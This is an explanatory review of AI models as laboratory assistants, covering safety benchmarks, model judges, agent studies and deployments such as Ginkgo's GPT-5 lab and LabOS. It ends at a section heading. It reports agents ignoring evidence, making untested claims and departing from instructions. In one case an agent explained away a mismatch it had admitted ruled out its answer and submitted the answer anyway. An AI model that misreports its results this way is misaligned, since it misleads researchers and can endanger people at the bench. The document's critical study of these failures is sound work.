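# Whether AI models can serve as laboratory assistants: how well test scores predict safe experimental planning and hazard checking

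## What a laboratory assistant does and how models are tested for the job

Language models, such as Claude and GPT, are AI systems that read and write text. Scientists use them to plan experiments, adapt protocols (written step-by-step procedures) and point out hazards. Vision-language models also take images, so a researcher can upload a photograph of a lab bench and ask what is wrong with the setup. Some laboratories connect a model to robots. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

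In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that more than 10% of graduate researchers surveyed at the University of Notre Dame regularly used language models for experimental design and details. More than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher on a five-point scale. The survey covered only one university, and present use is probably higher because today's models are much stronger.

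### Four jobs and what a mistake costs

The term "laboratory assistant" covers at least four jobs, which differ mainly in how much time a person has to catch a mistake before it does damage.

In planning, the model proposes an experiment or adapts an existing protocol to different equipment or quantities. A bad plan usually wastes time, materials and samples. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes how a system can also run the requested protocol and take a valid measurement but still ask the wrong research question. A changed step may introduce a hazard that the original protocol avoided. However, somebody normally reads a plan before acting on it and can stop if they notice a problem.

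Hazard checking means going through a plan or a scene and listing what could cause harm. The model can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm over something unreal or trivial. A missed hazard may leave the researcher worse off than no check at all, if they treat a clean report as permission to start. False alarms can also do harm, as chemists have long seen with safety data sheets. Suppliers must provide a sheet with every hazardous chemical, but the National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) notes that many of them list every conceivable health hazard without marking which ones matter. As a result, trained staff may fail to tell highly hazardous materials from relatively harmless ones. A model that lists trivial hazards alongside serious ones could cause the same problem.

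A model that guides a person at the bench answers questions during the experiment, when there is little time for a second opinion and a mistake can injure the person who asked. The people who ask most are likely to be beginners, who are the least able to recognise a wrong answer.

When a model directs robots, they may carry out its instructions before any person reads them. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for models that control laboratory robots, warns that a reasoning error then turns directly into a physical hazard. Scientific errors can get through as well. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, combined robots, databases and machine learning into a working system. In January 2026, however, the A-Lab team corrected its claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out.

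Some developers put automatic checks between the model and the machine. *LabGuard* (2026) presents a method for turning written safety rules into monitors that run while the robot works. Its collection starts from 203 rules: 71 from safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in the chemical database PubChem, 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers and 20 from reference works. Each rule is labelled with the substances concerned, the severity and the way to intervene. These monitors can stop only dangers covered by a written rule, so the model still has to identify the rest.

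### How laboratories assess risk

Laboratory safety depends on distinguishing hazard from risk. A hazard is a danger that belongs to a substance or an operation, and risk is the probability that someone gets hurt while working with it. The National Research Council says that risk can be reduced but hazard cannot.

American chemistry students learn a four-step safety method called RAMP, which stands for recognize, assess, minimize and prepare. Robert Hill and David Finster introduced it in a textbook, and the American Chemical Society's *Guidelines for Chemical Laboratory Safety in Academic Institutions* (2016) base their teaching goals on it. Liquid nitrogen, which laboratories use to keep samples cold, is a simple example of a hazard to which the method applies.

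Recognizing the hazards means knowing that the liquid injures skin and that it displaces oxygen in the air as it evaporates. Assessing the risk means judging how severe the harm would be and how likely. A small flask in a large ventilated hall poses little risk, while a big vessel in a closed storeroom could kill. Minimizing the risk means choosing precautions, which the American Chemical Society groups into equipment (ventilation, an oxygen alarm), procedures and training, and personal protection such as insulated gloves. Preparing means deciding before work begins what everyone will do if the alarm sounds, and finding the exits and emergency equipment.

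Only the first of these steps depends mostly on general knowledge. Assessment depends on the size of the room, the quantity used, the state of the ventilation and the experience of the person doing the work. A model that has none of these facts cannot do it, even if it has been trained on a lot of chemistry. The National Research Council places responsibility primarily on the person performing the experiment, with a supervisor to check and authorize the assessment, so a model's list of hazards is a draft for them to review.

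The main US workplace rule for this kind of work is the Laboratory standard (29 CFR 1910.1450), which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. It applies to employers whose staff handle small amounts of various hazardous chemicals outside production. According to OSHA's summary, these employers must write and carry out a Chemical Hygiene Plan that covers operating procedures, protective equipment, fume hoods, waste disposal, access to medical care and the people responsible.

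Several tests of AI models draw on OSHA's rules. Sun and colleagues took their safety criteria from OSHA standard 1910.1450. Experts wrote a first set of tasks based on it, GPT-5.2 generated more, and the team kept 164. Zhou and colleagues used OSHA's wider laboratory guidance, along with material from the World Health Organization and other bodies.

The choice gives a test authority but limits what it can measure. OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* defines a hazardous chemical by its danger to health, so questions drawn from this rule alone would barely cover fire, lasers or electricity. It also requires a plan that fits the chemicals in "that particular workplace", so part of the right answer depends on the laboratory and can't be included in a general test. Brown and Allen, two certified chemical hygiene officers writing in the trade magazine *Lab Manager*,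 also warn that following the rules is "rarely sufficient to prevent serious safety incidents."

### The formats of the tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The simplest kind is multiple choice. Marking is automatic and exact, and the random baseline, the score expected from guessing, is easy to calculate (25% with four options). The drawback is that the options include the right answer, so a model only has to recognize a hazard rather than think of it unaided.

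Suppose a student pours liquid nitrogen into a plastic bucket in a small storeroom, with the door shut and nobody else on the floor. A multiple-choice question about this could read: "Which is the most serious hazard? (a) lack of oxygen, (b) chemical fire, (c) radiation, (d) infection." A model that picks (a) gets full marks.

The free-text version of the same question is "List the hazards in this scene." To mark it, experts approve a reference answer, which here might list four points: lack of oxygen, cold burns, a bucket that may crack, and nobody near enough to help. A model that writes three good paragraphs on suffocation only covers one of the four points and scores 25%.

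So the same knowledge earns 100% in one format and 25% in the other. The two percentages are also on different scales, because random guessing would average 25% on the multiple-choice question and almost nothing on the free-text question. A fall in score between formats therefore shows that the second task is harder, but the size of the fall is difficult to interpret.

Rubric marking refines the free-text format by weighting each point an answer should cover. If lack of oxygen is worth five marks out of ten and the other three hazards share the rest, an answer that names only lack of oxygen earns a rubric score of 50%. Weights let markers give more credit for identifying a deadly hazard than a painful one. However, a model can raise its score by listing every hazard it can think of, unless the rubric also deducts marks for false alarms.

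Marking by experts is slow and expensive, so many teams use a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers. How far to trust a model judge depends on what it has to decide. Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini the narrow task of deciding whether an answer covered each point of the reference answer. They reviewed more than 200 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

Sun and colleagues set models the harder task of writing plans. GPT-4o scored each plan out of 100 for whether it was workable and safe, and a separate pass rate measured how often the plans agreed with experts' plans. GPT-4o's own plans scored 78.4 but had a pass rate of only 32.9%, while people with relevant training scored 88.4 and had a pass rate of 85.4%. The researchers attribute the gap between GPT-4o's two results to lenient judging.

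Two other possible explanations don't account for the whole gap. A safe plan can differ from the expert's, and GPT-4o was grading its own work in this case. But the human plans matched the reference well (although the annotators may have shared the experts' conventions), and other companies' models show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 73.7 on the judge's scale and passed 42.1% of the time. A high score from a model judge for a whole plan is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

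The most realistic test is a trial with people in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or robots handle chemicals or biological material. Some participants work with a model and others without one, and researchers compare what each group achieves. The trial measures the person and the model together, including whether the person understands the model's advice, follows it or catches errors in it. These trials are slow and expensive, so researchers run far fewer of them than benchmarks.

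### From tests towards real use

Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, combines several of these formats in a four-part method for evaluating models as scientific research assistants, described in *EAIRA* (2025). Multiple-choice questions test factual recall, and open-response questions test reasoning and problem-solving. In "lab-style" experiments, evaluators study in detail how a model performs as a research assistant under controlled conditions. In "field-style" experiments, they collect exchanges between many researchers and a model across a wide range of sciences.

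The scheme gives up some control to gain realism. Anyone can rerun a multiple-choice test on a new model within a day and compare the result with last year's. A field-style experiment includes vague, half-formed requests that nobody would think to write into a benchmark, but these requests have no reference answers, and two models may receive quite different ones. It makes sense to run the parts side by side because each covers a weakness of another. TPC's *AI Evaluation Tutorial* (2026), training material from a consortium for scientific AI, still puts lab-style and field-style experiments on the same timetable as benchmarks.

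The "lab" in "lab-style" refers to controlled conditions, not necessarily to a bench with chemicals. Much of a research assistant's work, such as searching the literature or deriving an equation, is done at a computer, and a model could do well in all four parts of Argonne's scheme before anyone had followed its advice in a physical experiment.

### Predictive validity

Psychologists call what is missing "predictive validity", which is how well a test score predicts performance in the setting one cares about. For laboratory assistants, the question is whether a high score on isolated tasks, such as naming equipment or choosing the right precaution from four options, justifies trusting the model in a real laboratory.

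The usual measure of how well a test predicts laboratory performance is a correlation. Each model *i* has a test score *xᵢ* and a laboratory result *yᵢ*, and the correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together across all the models. A value of 1 means the test predicts perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't predict at all. A drop in scores between the test and the laboratory does not by itself lower the correlation. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a test and then 60, 50 and 40 in the laboratory, all three have done badly, but the test has still predicted perfectly because each result is 30 points below the test score. If they score 40, 60 and 50 in the laboratory instead, the average is the same, but a laboratory that bought the model with the highest test score would get the worst of the three.

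Sun and colleagues came close to this design by giving the same models both multiple-choice questions and free-text tasks about laboratory scenes. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on multiple choice, but their safety scores, averaged over the free-text measures, were 41.7 and 51.2 respectively. They conclude that multiple choice is a poor predictor.

Their full results support the narrower claim that multiple-choice scores separate weak models from strong ones but are a poor guide to safety scores in the middle range. Models below 65% on multiple choice had safety scores between 22.8 and 32.1, and models above 76% had safety scores between 45.5 and 53.7. Models between 72% and 75% had safety scores from 17.6 to 51.2. Without the lowest, a small model that scored close to zero on planning, the range is still 33.2 to 51.2. A laboratory choosing between two models in this middle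 range would therefore learn little from their multiple-choice scores.

Even so, this only shows how well one written test predicts another. The models answered questions about images that a robot had recorded, and the scores do not measure what would have happened if someone had carried out the plans. To find out whether benchmark scores predict performance in a physical laboratory, researchers would have to test the same models in both settings, with the same instructions and the same kind of user for each. They would also need a fair number of models, since a correlation across two or three means very little. Serious accidents are too rare to count in a study of ordinary size, so the researchers would have to count something more frequent, such as steps done correctly or the times a supervisor had to step in.

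## The case that models should not yet be relied on in the laboratory

Two research groups have made the fullest case against relying on models in the laboratory. One is the team from the University of Notre Dame and IBM that built LabSafety Bench. The other has formed around Kevin Jablonka, who studies AI in materials science at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, and N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a materials scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi. Neither group wants to keep models out of the laboratory. They object to acting on a model's plan or hazard list without an independent check. Their argument has four premises:

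1. Models may match familiar patterns instead of reasoning about the situation in front of them.
2. Fluent answers attract trust that the models have not earned.
3. Laboratory mistakes can be irreversible.
4. Greater general ability has not reliably brought better safety judgement.

The argument also depends on the premises about trust and irreversibility, because errors from pattern matching would do little harm if users caught them or could start again. The premise about general ability is a response to the objection that the next model will fix the problem.

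### Familiar patterns and unfamiliar situations

In one LabSafety Bench scenario, students heat flammable solvents in open containers. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which risks would remain if everyone used the equipment correctly. It repeatedly named fire but left out burns from hot containers and the harm from breathing vapour. The researchers often saw models focus on the hazard that seemed most dramatic and neglect the others.

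That looks like pattern matching, since safety texts mention flammable solvents and fire together, but a hurried person might give the same answer. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, looked for more direct evidence. They showed vision-language models pictures of crystal structures and counted the Google results for each structure as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the training data. In all four tasks they examined, the structures that models got right were more prominent online than those they got wrong. This held even for counting the different kinds of atom in the picture, which should not depend on how well known the crystal is.

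Famous crystals may also be simpler, which would produce some of the same correlation, so the researchers say only that models "might rely more on pattern matching than genuine scientific reasoning." They also think better training data could fix some of the weaknesses they found, particularly in spatial reasoning. This premise is therefore an empirical claim about particular models from 2024, and it may not hold for later ones.

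It is also hard to tell from answers alone whether a model solved a problem by reasoning or from memory. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that nobody can generally tell. It is easier to study how a model responds when the evidence contradicts it.

### The 2026 study of agents that disregard evidence

Jablonka, Krishnan and their colleagues examined that question in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). They tested agents, which are language models that can call tools over many steps, in more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task. They used three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) and two scaffolds, the software that passes instructions and results between model and tools. One scaffold prompted the model to write out its reasoning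 between steps, and the other only let it call tools.

Most tasks had several difficulty levels. The table gives average scores in percent for the better of the two scaffolds. Where there are two numbers, they are for the easiest and hardest levels.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a molecule's structure from spectra | 42, 39 | 6, 3 | 6, 7 |
| Identify metal ions in a simulated solution | 60, 28 | 6, 0 | 16, 2 |
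| Infer a hidden network of resistors | 73 | 0 | 47 |
| Plan a synthesis route within a budget | 88, 38 | 85, 18 | 78, 3 |
| Operate a real atomic force microscope | 100, 0 | 60, 0 | 20, 40 |
| Run molecular simulations | 80, 70 | 13, 20 | 60, 40 |
| Build a model of a molecule on a catalyst surface | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Train a program to predict a material's properties | 100 | 73 | 80 |

The researchers conclude that agents can carry out a workflow but do badly when they must form and test hypotheses. The scores only partly support this, because how much the instructions leave open seems to matter as much as the kind of task. Operating the microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip, counts as a workflow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time at the easiest level, where the instructions specified every scan setting. At the third of four levels, where the instructions gave less guidance,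 all three models scored zero.

Factual knowledge did not predict these results well. Each of the three models answered 88% of the knowledge questions about the microscope correctly, yet they scored 100%, 60% and 20% on the easiest microscope task. Krishnan's group had found the same problem in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), which tested four older models on 100 tasks with a real microscope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led earlier question-and-answer tests in materials science but did much worse than GPT-4o at running the instrument. Some agents also departed from their instructions, which the researchers consider a safety concern for self-driving laboratories.

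The 2026 team analysed transcripts of more than 600 runs to study the reasoning as well as the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgement, and marked the links between steps. A result that informed no later judgement counted as ignored evidence. Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of them.

Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the transcripts and made a claim without testing it in 53%. They replaced a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a structure for an unknown molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that this mismatch ruled the structure out, but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the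 structure as its final answer.

A run that gathers twenty results and leaves one unused counts as ignoring evidence, just like a run that uses none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls and had the highest rate of ignored evidence (81%), although it was the best at most tasks. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate (35%) and usually did worse. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that agents clung to a refuted idea in the other 74% of runs. A more telling measure is the share of runs in which an agent met a contradiction and left it unresolved, which was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. The study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how chemists would score on the same measures.

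Two further results strengthen the sceptical case. First, when the researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate in workflow tasks. Agents working out structures, identifying ions or planning syntheses improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Second, in the hypothesis-driven tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed four times out of four was below 10%, so one good run would give a laboratory little reason to expect another.

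The choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in results, and the choice of scaffold, the software around the model, for 1.5%. The team concludes that better scaffolds can't repair the reasoning and that developers will have to improve it through training. But both scaffolds were simple, with a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task, and the team acknowledges leaving out more elaborate designs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes one such design, a protocol that requires an agent to attach evidence to each hypothesis and reach a verdict on it. In one computational study of materials, an agent raised its confidence in a hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. More capable models used the whole protocol, while weaker ones proposed fewer hypotheses. In one run, a model did the computations but never connected the results to any hypothesis.

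That suggests the failing would shrink as models improve, and one measure in the 2026 study supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses after contrary evidence in 41% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. It was the newest of the three, released in September 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The study did not test hazard checking, so we can only infer that an agent that explains away a mismatched spectrum might well do the same with an unexpected temperature reading.

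### The illusion of understanding

The premise about trust concerns people more than models. It comes mainly from *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a perspective article in *Nature* by the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett (2024). They define an illusion of understanding as a mistaken belief about one's own understanding. The most relevant kind here is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain something in more detail than they can.

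The illusion arises because people rely on others for knowledge they lack, which is useful, but easily mistake that knowledge for their own. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett describe, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Other studies found that people overrate their knowledge after searching the internet, and that students do so after answering test questions with AI help.

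Suppose a graduate student asks a model to adapt a protocol to a larger vessel, and the model returns a list of steps with a reason for each. The student finds the reasons sensible and feels familiar with the plan. But when a supervisor asks what will happen if the cooling fails halfway through, the student has no idea. The plan may be sound, but the student could not have noticed if it weren't, and will be slow to react if something goes wrong at the bench.

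Laboratory conditions make people more likely to trust AI. In the experiments that Messeri and Crockett review, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, required deliberation, was difficult or added to a heavy workload. They also trusted it more outside their own field, where they were least able to spot a mistake. A student who has to handle an unfamiliar chemical before a deadline meets most of these conditions.

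Zhou and colleagues use the phrase a little differently. They worry mainly that researchers will overestimate the model, whereas Messeri and Crockett mean that researchers overestimate themselves. Publishing a model's error rate could correct the first mistake, but it would not show the student what they don't understand about their own experiment.

Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated AI cannot overcome the illusion and may amplify it as the tools become more convincingly human-like. One plausible reason is that someone who has seen a model be right fifty times will probably read the fifty-first plan less closely. But a model that is rarely wrong gives misplaced trust fewer chances to do damage, so total harm could fall even as the illusion grows. The size of the effect at the bench is still unknown. The experiments behind the argument did not involve researchers following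 a model's plan, and Messeri and Crockett list as an open question whether expertise protects against the illusion.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A laboratory mistake can do permanent harm, such as when a student inhales a toxic vapour, whereas a programmer who runs bad code can often restore a backup. To illustrate the danger, Zhou and colleagues cite US Chemical Safety Board records of accidental releases between April 2020 and July 2024, which involved 57 deaths, 227 serious injuries and 197 cases of substantial property damage. They also describe a 2023 accident at GMFC Labs in Visakhapatnam, India, where static electricity set off an explosion in an ethanol pipeline.

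These examples show how bad a chemical accident can be, but they are not evidence about AI, so they don't show how often a model's advice would lead to one. The American figures cover accidental releases in general, not just those in laboratories, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the explosion in India had mainly conventional causes.

Some harm from laboratory chemicals cannot be undone, and better models could only make the mistakes that cause it rarer. But many laboratory mistakes only ruin a sample or waste a week's work, so this concern applies to fewer cases than sceptics sometimes imply. It also applies equally to bad advice from a colleague, which supervisors already have to catch. Sceptics worry in particular that supervisors are more likely to miss errors in a plan that is fluent and well organised.

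### General ability and safety judgement

Zhou and colleagues found that larger, newer or more advanced models do not always perform better on safety. The small GPT-4o-mini scored higher than both the larger GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini in their test of listing hazards. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the earlier Gemini 1.5 Flash at predicting the consequences of an unsafe action.

Some of this came from the scoring, because GPT-4o-mini wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the reference answer. When the researchers made every model name exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini consistently scored higher than GPT-4o-mini. A similar reversal among Mistral's models persisted, so list length does not fully explain the results.

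This is the weakest of the four premises. A few exceptions show that a newer model is not guaranteed to be safer, but a laboratory choosing a model wants to know whether newer ones are usually safer, and by how much. The corrected GPT results suggest that general ability helps. New evidence is also more likely to bear on this premise than on the others, since every release of a stronger model tests it again. If it fails, the sceptics lose their reply to people who would simply wait for better models, though the case for checking irreversible steps would still stand.

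### The uses that sceptics accept

Krishnan told Science News that AI systems are best suited to well-defined tasks "where we know exactly what we want", and Jablonka agrees that they can be very useful in science. Alampara and colleagues see promise in models as assistive tools, provided people understand their limits and build the work around their strengths. Messeri and Crockett consider the risks low for routine tasks and for work that researchers could do themselves, such as writing code they already know how to write. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to choose models that score well and to verify the models' recommendations.

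When a model helps with routine tasks, the user can usually recognise a wrong answer. A researcher who asks it to convert a protocol's units or extract numbers from a table can compare the output with the original. Mistakes in hazard checking are harder to notice because an incomplete list of hazards can look just like a complete one, and a researcher who could see what was missing would have had less need to ask. The sceptical argument is therefore compatible with using models for much everyday planning and paperwork, but not with relying on an unchecked hazard list.

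## The case that models are already useful in laboratories

Supporters of using models now can accept that models make mistakes. They argue that a model's help can be worth the effort of checking it, provided any mistakes the checks miss do little damage.

Suppose a biologist needs two hours to lay out an experiment by hand and 20 minutes to check a layout that a model has drafted. Even if one draft in five is unusable and the biologist has to start again, the average time is 44 minutes (20 minutes of checking plus a fifth of two hours), a saving of more than an hour. This only works when checking is much quicker than doing the task, so the argument is strongest for bounded work such as drafting a layout or searching old results. *Medical school lab scientists get a new partner*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, gives the example of custom-built agents that help researchers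 search past experiments when they design new ones.

Automated equipment can limit the damage from a bad plan. A liquid-dispensing robot can use only the ingredients someone has loaded, and software can reject an instruction that would overfill a container. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's request into instructions for an automated workstation. According to R&D World, its self-checks can catch errors before the instructions reach the hardware.

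Experiments then expose many of the remaining errors. If a recipe for a glowing protein is wrong, the sample doesn't glow, and the scientist or the model can try something else the next day.

The last argument is that models should be compared with the help people would have without them. A student working late may have only a search engine and an old protocol, and experienced scientists make mistakes too. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* cites a 2016 *Nature* survey in which more than 70% of researchers had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. That figure counts researchers who had ever failed, so it isn't an error rate, but it does show the human standard is far from perfect. The sceptics' study of AI agents tested no people, so it can't show that a model is worse than the help a student would otherwise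 get.

Saying that models are "useful in laboratories" can mean any of three things:

- **Useful under supervision:** a model saves time or improves results when a scientist checks its work.
- **Able to run routine experiments:** a model can design repeated runs of an established kind of experiment, and robots can carry them out, without a person approving each one.
- **Able to judge safety:** a model can tell whether a plan or scene is dangerous, reliably enough for people to act on its verdict.

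A model could do the first two well and still be poor at judging safety.

### The first systems

Two early systems showed that a language model could turn a written request into a physical result. One was Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023). It combined several language models with tools for searching the web, reading documents and running code. According to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023), its experiments included the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two standard ways of joining carbon-based molecules.

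ChemCrow gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) report that the system planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts (small organic molecules that speed up reactions). An earlier version of the paper, *ChemCrow* (2023), covers 14 uses and describes a connection to a robotic synthesis platform.

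ChemCrow was built to assist expert chemists and to make chemistry more accessible to non-experts. The case for supervised use applies only to the experts, because they can check the output. Both systems produced too few physical results to estimate a success rate.

### GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

The largest published test so far was at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company with a laboratory where robots pass samples between instruments. Its scientists use AI to translate experimental designs into instructions for the robots, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026). In a project with OpenAI, Ginkgo also had GPT-5 design the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues report the results in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

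The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the brightness. In each round, GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software checked them, and robots made them on plates with 384 wells. GPT-5 then analysed the yields, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

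In six months and six rounds, the robots ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed, containing 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals, 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, for the whole project. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, and its yield per litre was 27% higher.

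A lucky measurement is unlikely to explain the result. The team lists its six best mixtures, and even the most expensive, at $470 per gram, beat the Stanford recipe by 33%. However, the Stanford figures come from that laboratory's own publication, not a side-by-side test.

It is harder to tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. At the Stanford recipe's cost per litre, the higher yield alone would have cut the price to about $551 per gram, which accounts for roughly half the total saving. Most of the other half came from using less cell extract and DNA, which make up more than 90% of the Stanford recipe's cost. The robots' standard workflow added a constant amount of each to every well, so Ginkgo's staff seem to have chosen the lower amounts. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, because its mixtures kept the yield high with less of both.

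The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team changed several things at once. Buntz (2026) explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that GPT-5 received internet access, data analysis tools and the Stanford team's paper just as Ginkgo switched to better DNA and cell extract. Jewett told *Nature* that the resulting recipe was "broadly similar" to Stanford's.

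Clearer evidence of GPT-5's contribution comes from before it had that paper, when it suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, the same substitution that was central to Stanford's saving. GPT-5 may have picked up the idea from older research, but the suggestion was still useful. It proposed more than 20 new ingredients in total, and several ended up in the best mixtures.

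People still did much of the work. Staff from the two companies chose the problem, the goal and the limits on what GPT-5 could vary. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the materials, loaded and unloaded the machines and monitored the laboratory remotely. Early on, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that yields from copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Staff responded by reformulating several stock solutions, and the typical variation then fell to 17%.

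Staff also retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. On the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein. OpenAI acknowledges that protocol improvements and reagent handling needed human oversight, and that the saving applies to one protein. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

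The project also produced some evidence on whether plans that look good produce good results. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and graded GPT-5's designs, and the team used the grades to choose which ones to run. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling after the team stopped using the grades. These results give a laboratory little reason to choose experiments by having another model grade the plans, though they don't prove that the grades were worthless. The team may have run few of the worst-graded designs, which would make any link between grades and results harder to see.

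Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number to fit in more ingredients than the specified volume allowed, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the error and ran the plate at a slightly larger volume. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, and no protein formed. The software had missed both errors, but neither ruined more than one plate.

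The project is good evidence that a model can be useful under supervision. It also shows that a model can run a routine experiment when people have fixed the workflow, prepared the materials and set the limits. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current models might need less help with the same task.

### Self-driving laboratories and the people on call

Many self-driving laboratories still rely on people when something physical goes wrong. At A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt work. The robots can't always reset themselves, so the system alerts a graduate student. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how the student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

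Sisson reports that A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't say how often people have to step in. That figure matters a great deal for the claim that models can run routine experiments, because a laboratory that needs help every hour needs a night shift rather than the one person on call who would be enough if it needed help once a month. Staff numbers give a rough idea of how much help is needed. An Innovative Genomics Institute project on the gut microbes of cattle runs a $1 million automated setup with one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

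The robots can call for help only when the system detects a fault. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in a chemical self-driving laboratory, tests whether vision-language models can detect them. Four small general models scored between 47% and 60% on this yes-or-no task, where guessing would score about 50%. They identified when the failure happened at most 14% of the time and judged its severity correctly in 18% to 49% of cases. Larger models would probably do better, and the LabRobFail team has built a specialised model. Still, a laboratory would be unwise to replace its ordinary sensors and alarms with a small general model monitoring a camera feed.

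Some researchers want people to stay involved even when the machines work well. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* describes a roadmap for automating synthetic biology, and the roadmap's creators consider fully blind automation ethically unacceptable. They want a human checkpoint at every transition between designing, building, testing and learning, and they want people to oversee compliance with biosafety rules.

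### Smart goggles for beginners

LabOS uses AI to help scientists with laboratory work done by hand. A team led by Le Cong at Stanford and Mengdi Wang at Princeton built it in partnership with NVIDIA. The scientist wears glasses that stream video to a vision-language model in 5- to 10-second clips. The model compares the video with the written protocol, gives the next step and warns about mistakes such as a lapse in sterile technique.

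*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on more than 200 videos that seven researchers recorded in real laboratories. Experts scored the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at writing out the procedure shown in a video, with 2.86, but leading models scored only about 2 at identifying errors. The team then trained its own model on laboratory videos. The largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy on videos not used in training and beat GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure.

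This suggests that specialised training helps considerably. However, the test videos came from the same collections as the training videos, so accuracy could be lower in an unfamiliar laboratory. A single accuracy figure also combines missed errors with false alarms, which have different consequences for the person doing the experiment.

There is much less evidence that LabOS helps beginners. The researchers recorded experts inserting a gene into cells and used the recordings to guide junior scientists through the same work. The junior scientists achieved "over 80% efficiency", measured by how much of the intended protein the cells made. Cong told Scientific American that after one week of training with LabOS, the junior scientists' results were indistinguishable from those of experts.

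Cong and colleagues don't report how many junior scientists took part or how similar beginners did without the glasses. A week with a colleague or a video of the expert might have worked just as well. Measuring the benefit requires a comparison group, such as the one in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a randomised trial with 153 participants. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who didn't work on LabOS, called the work promising but told Scientific American that the field needs common standards for evaluating such systems. Stanford, which offers the technology for licensing, lists it as a laboratory prototype.

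For now, LabOS makes it plausible that a model can help a supervised beginner. It doesn't show how much the help is worth.

### Why these successes don't show safety judgement

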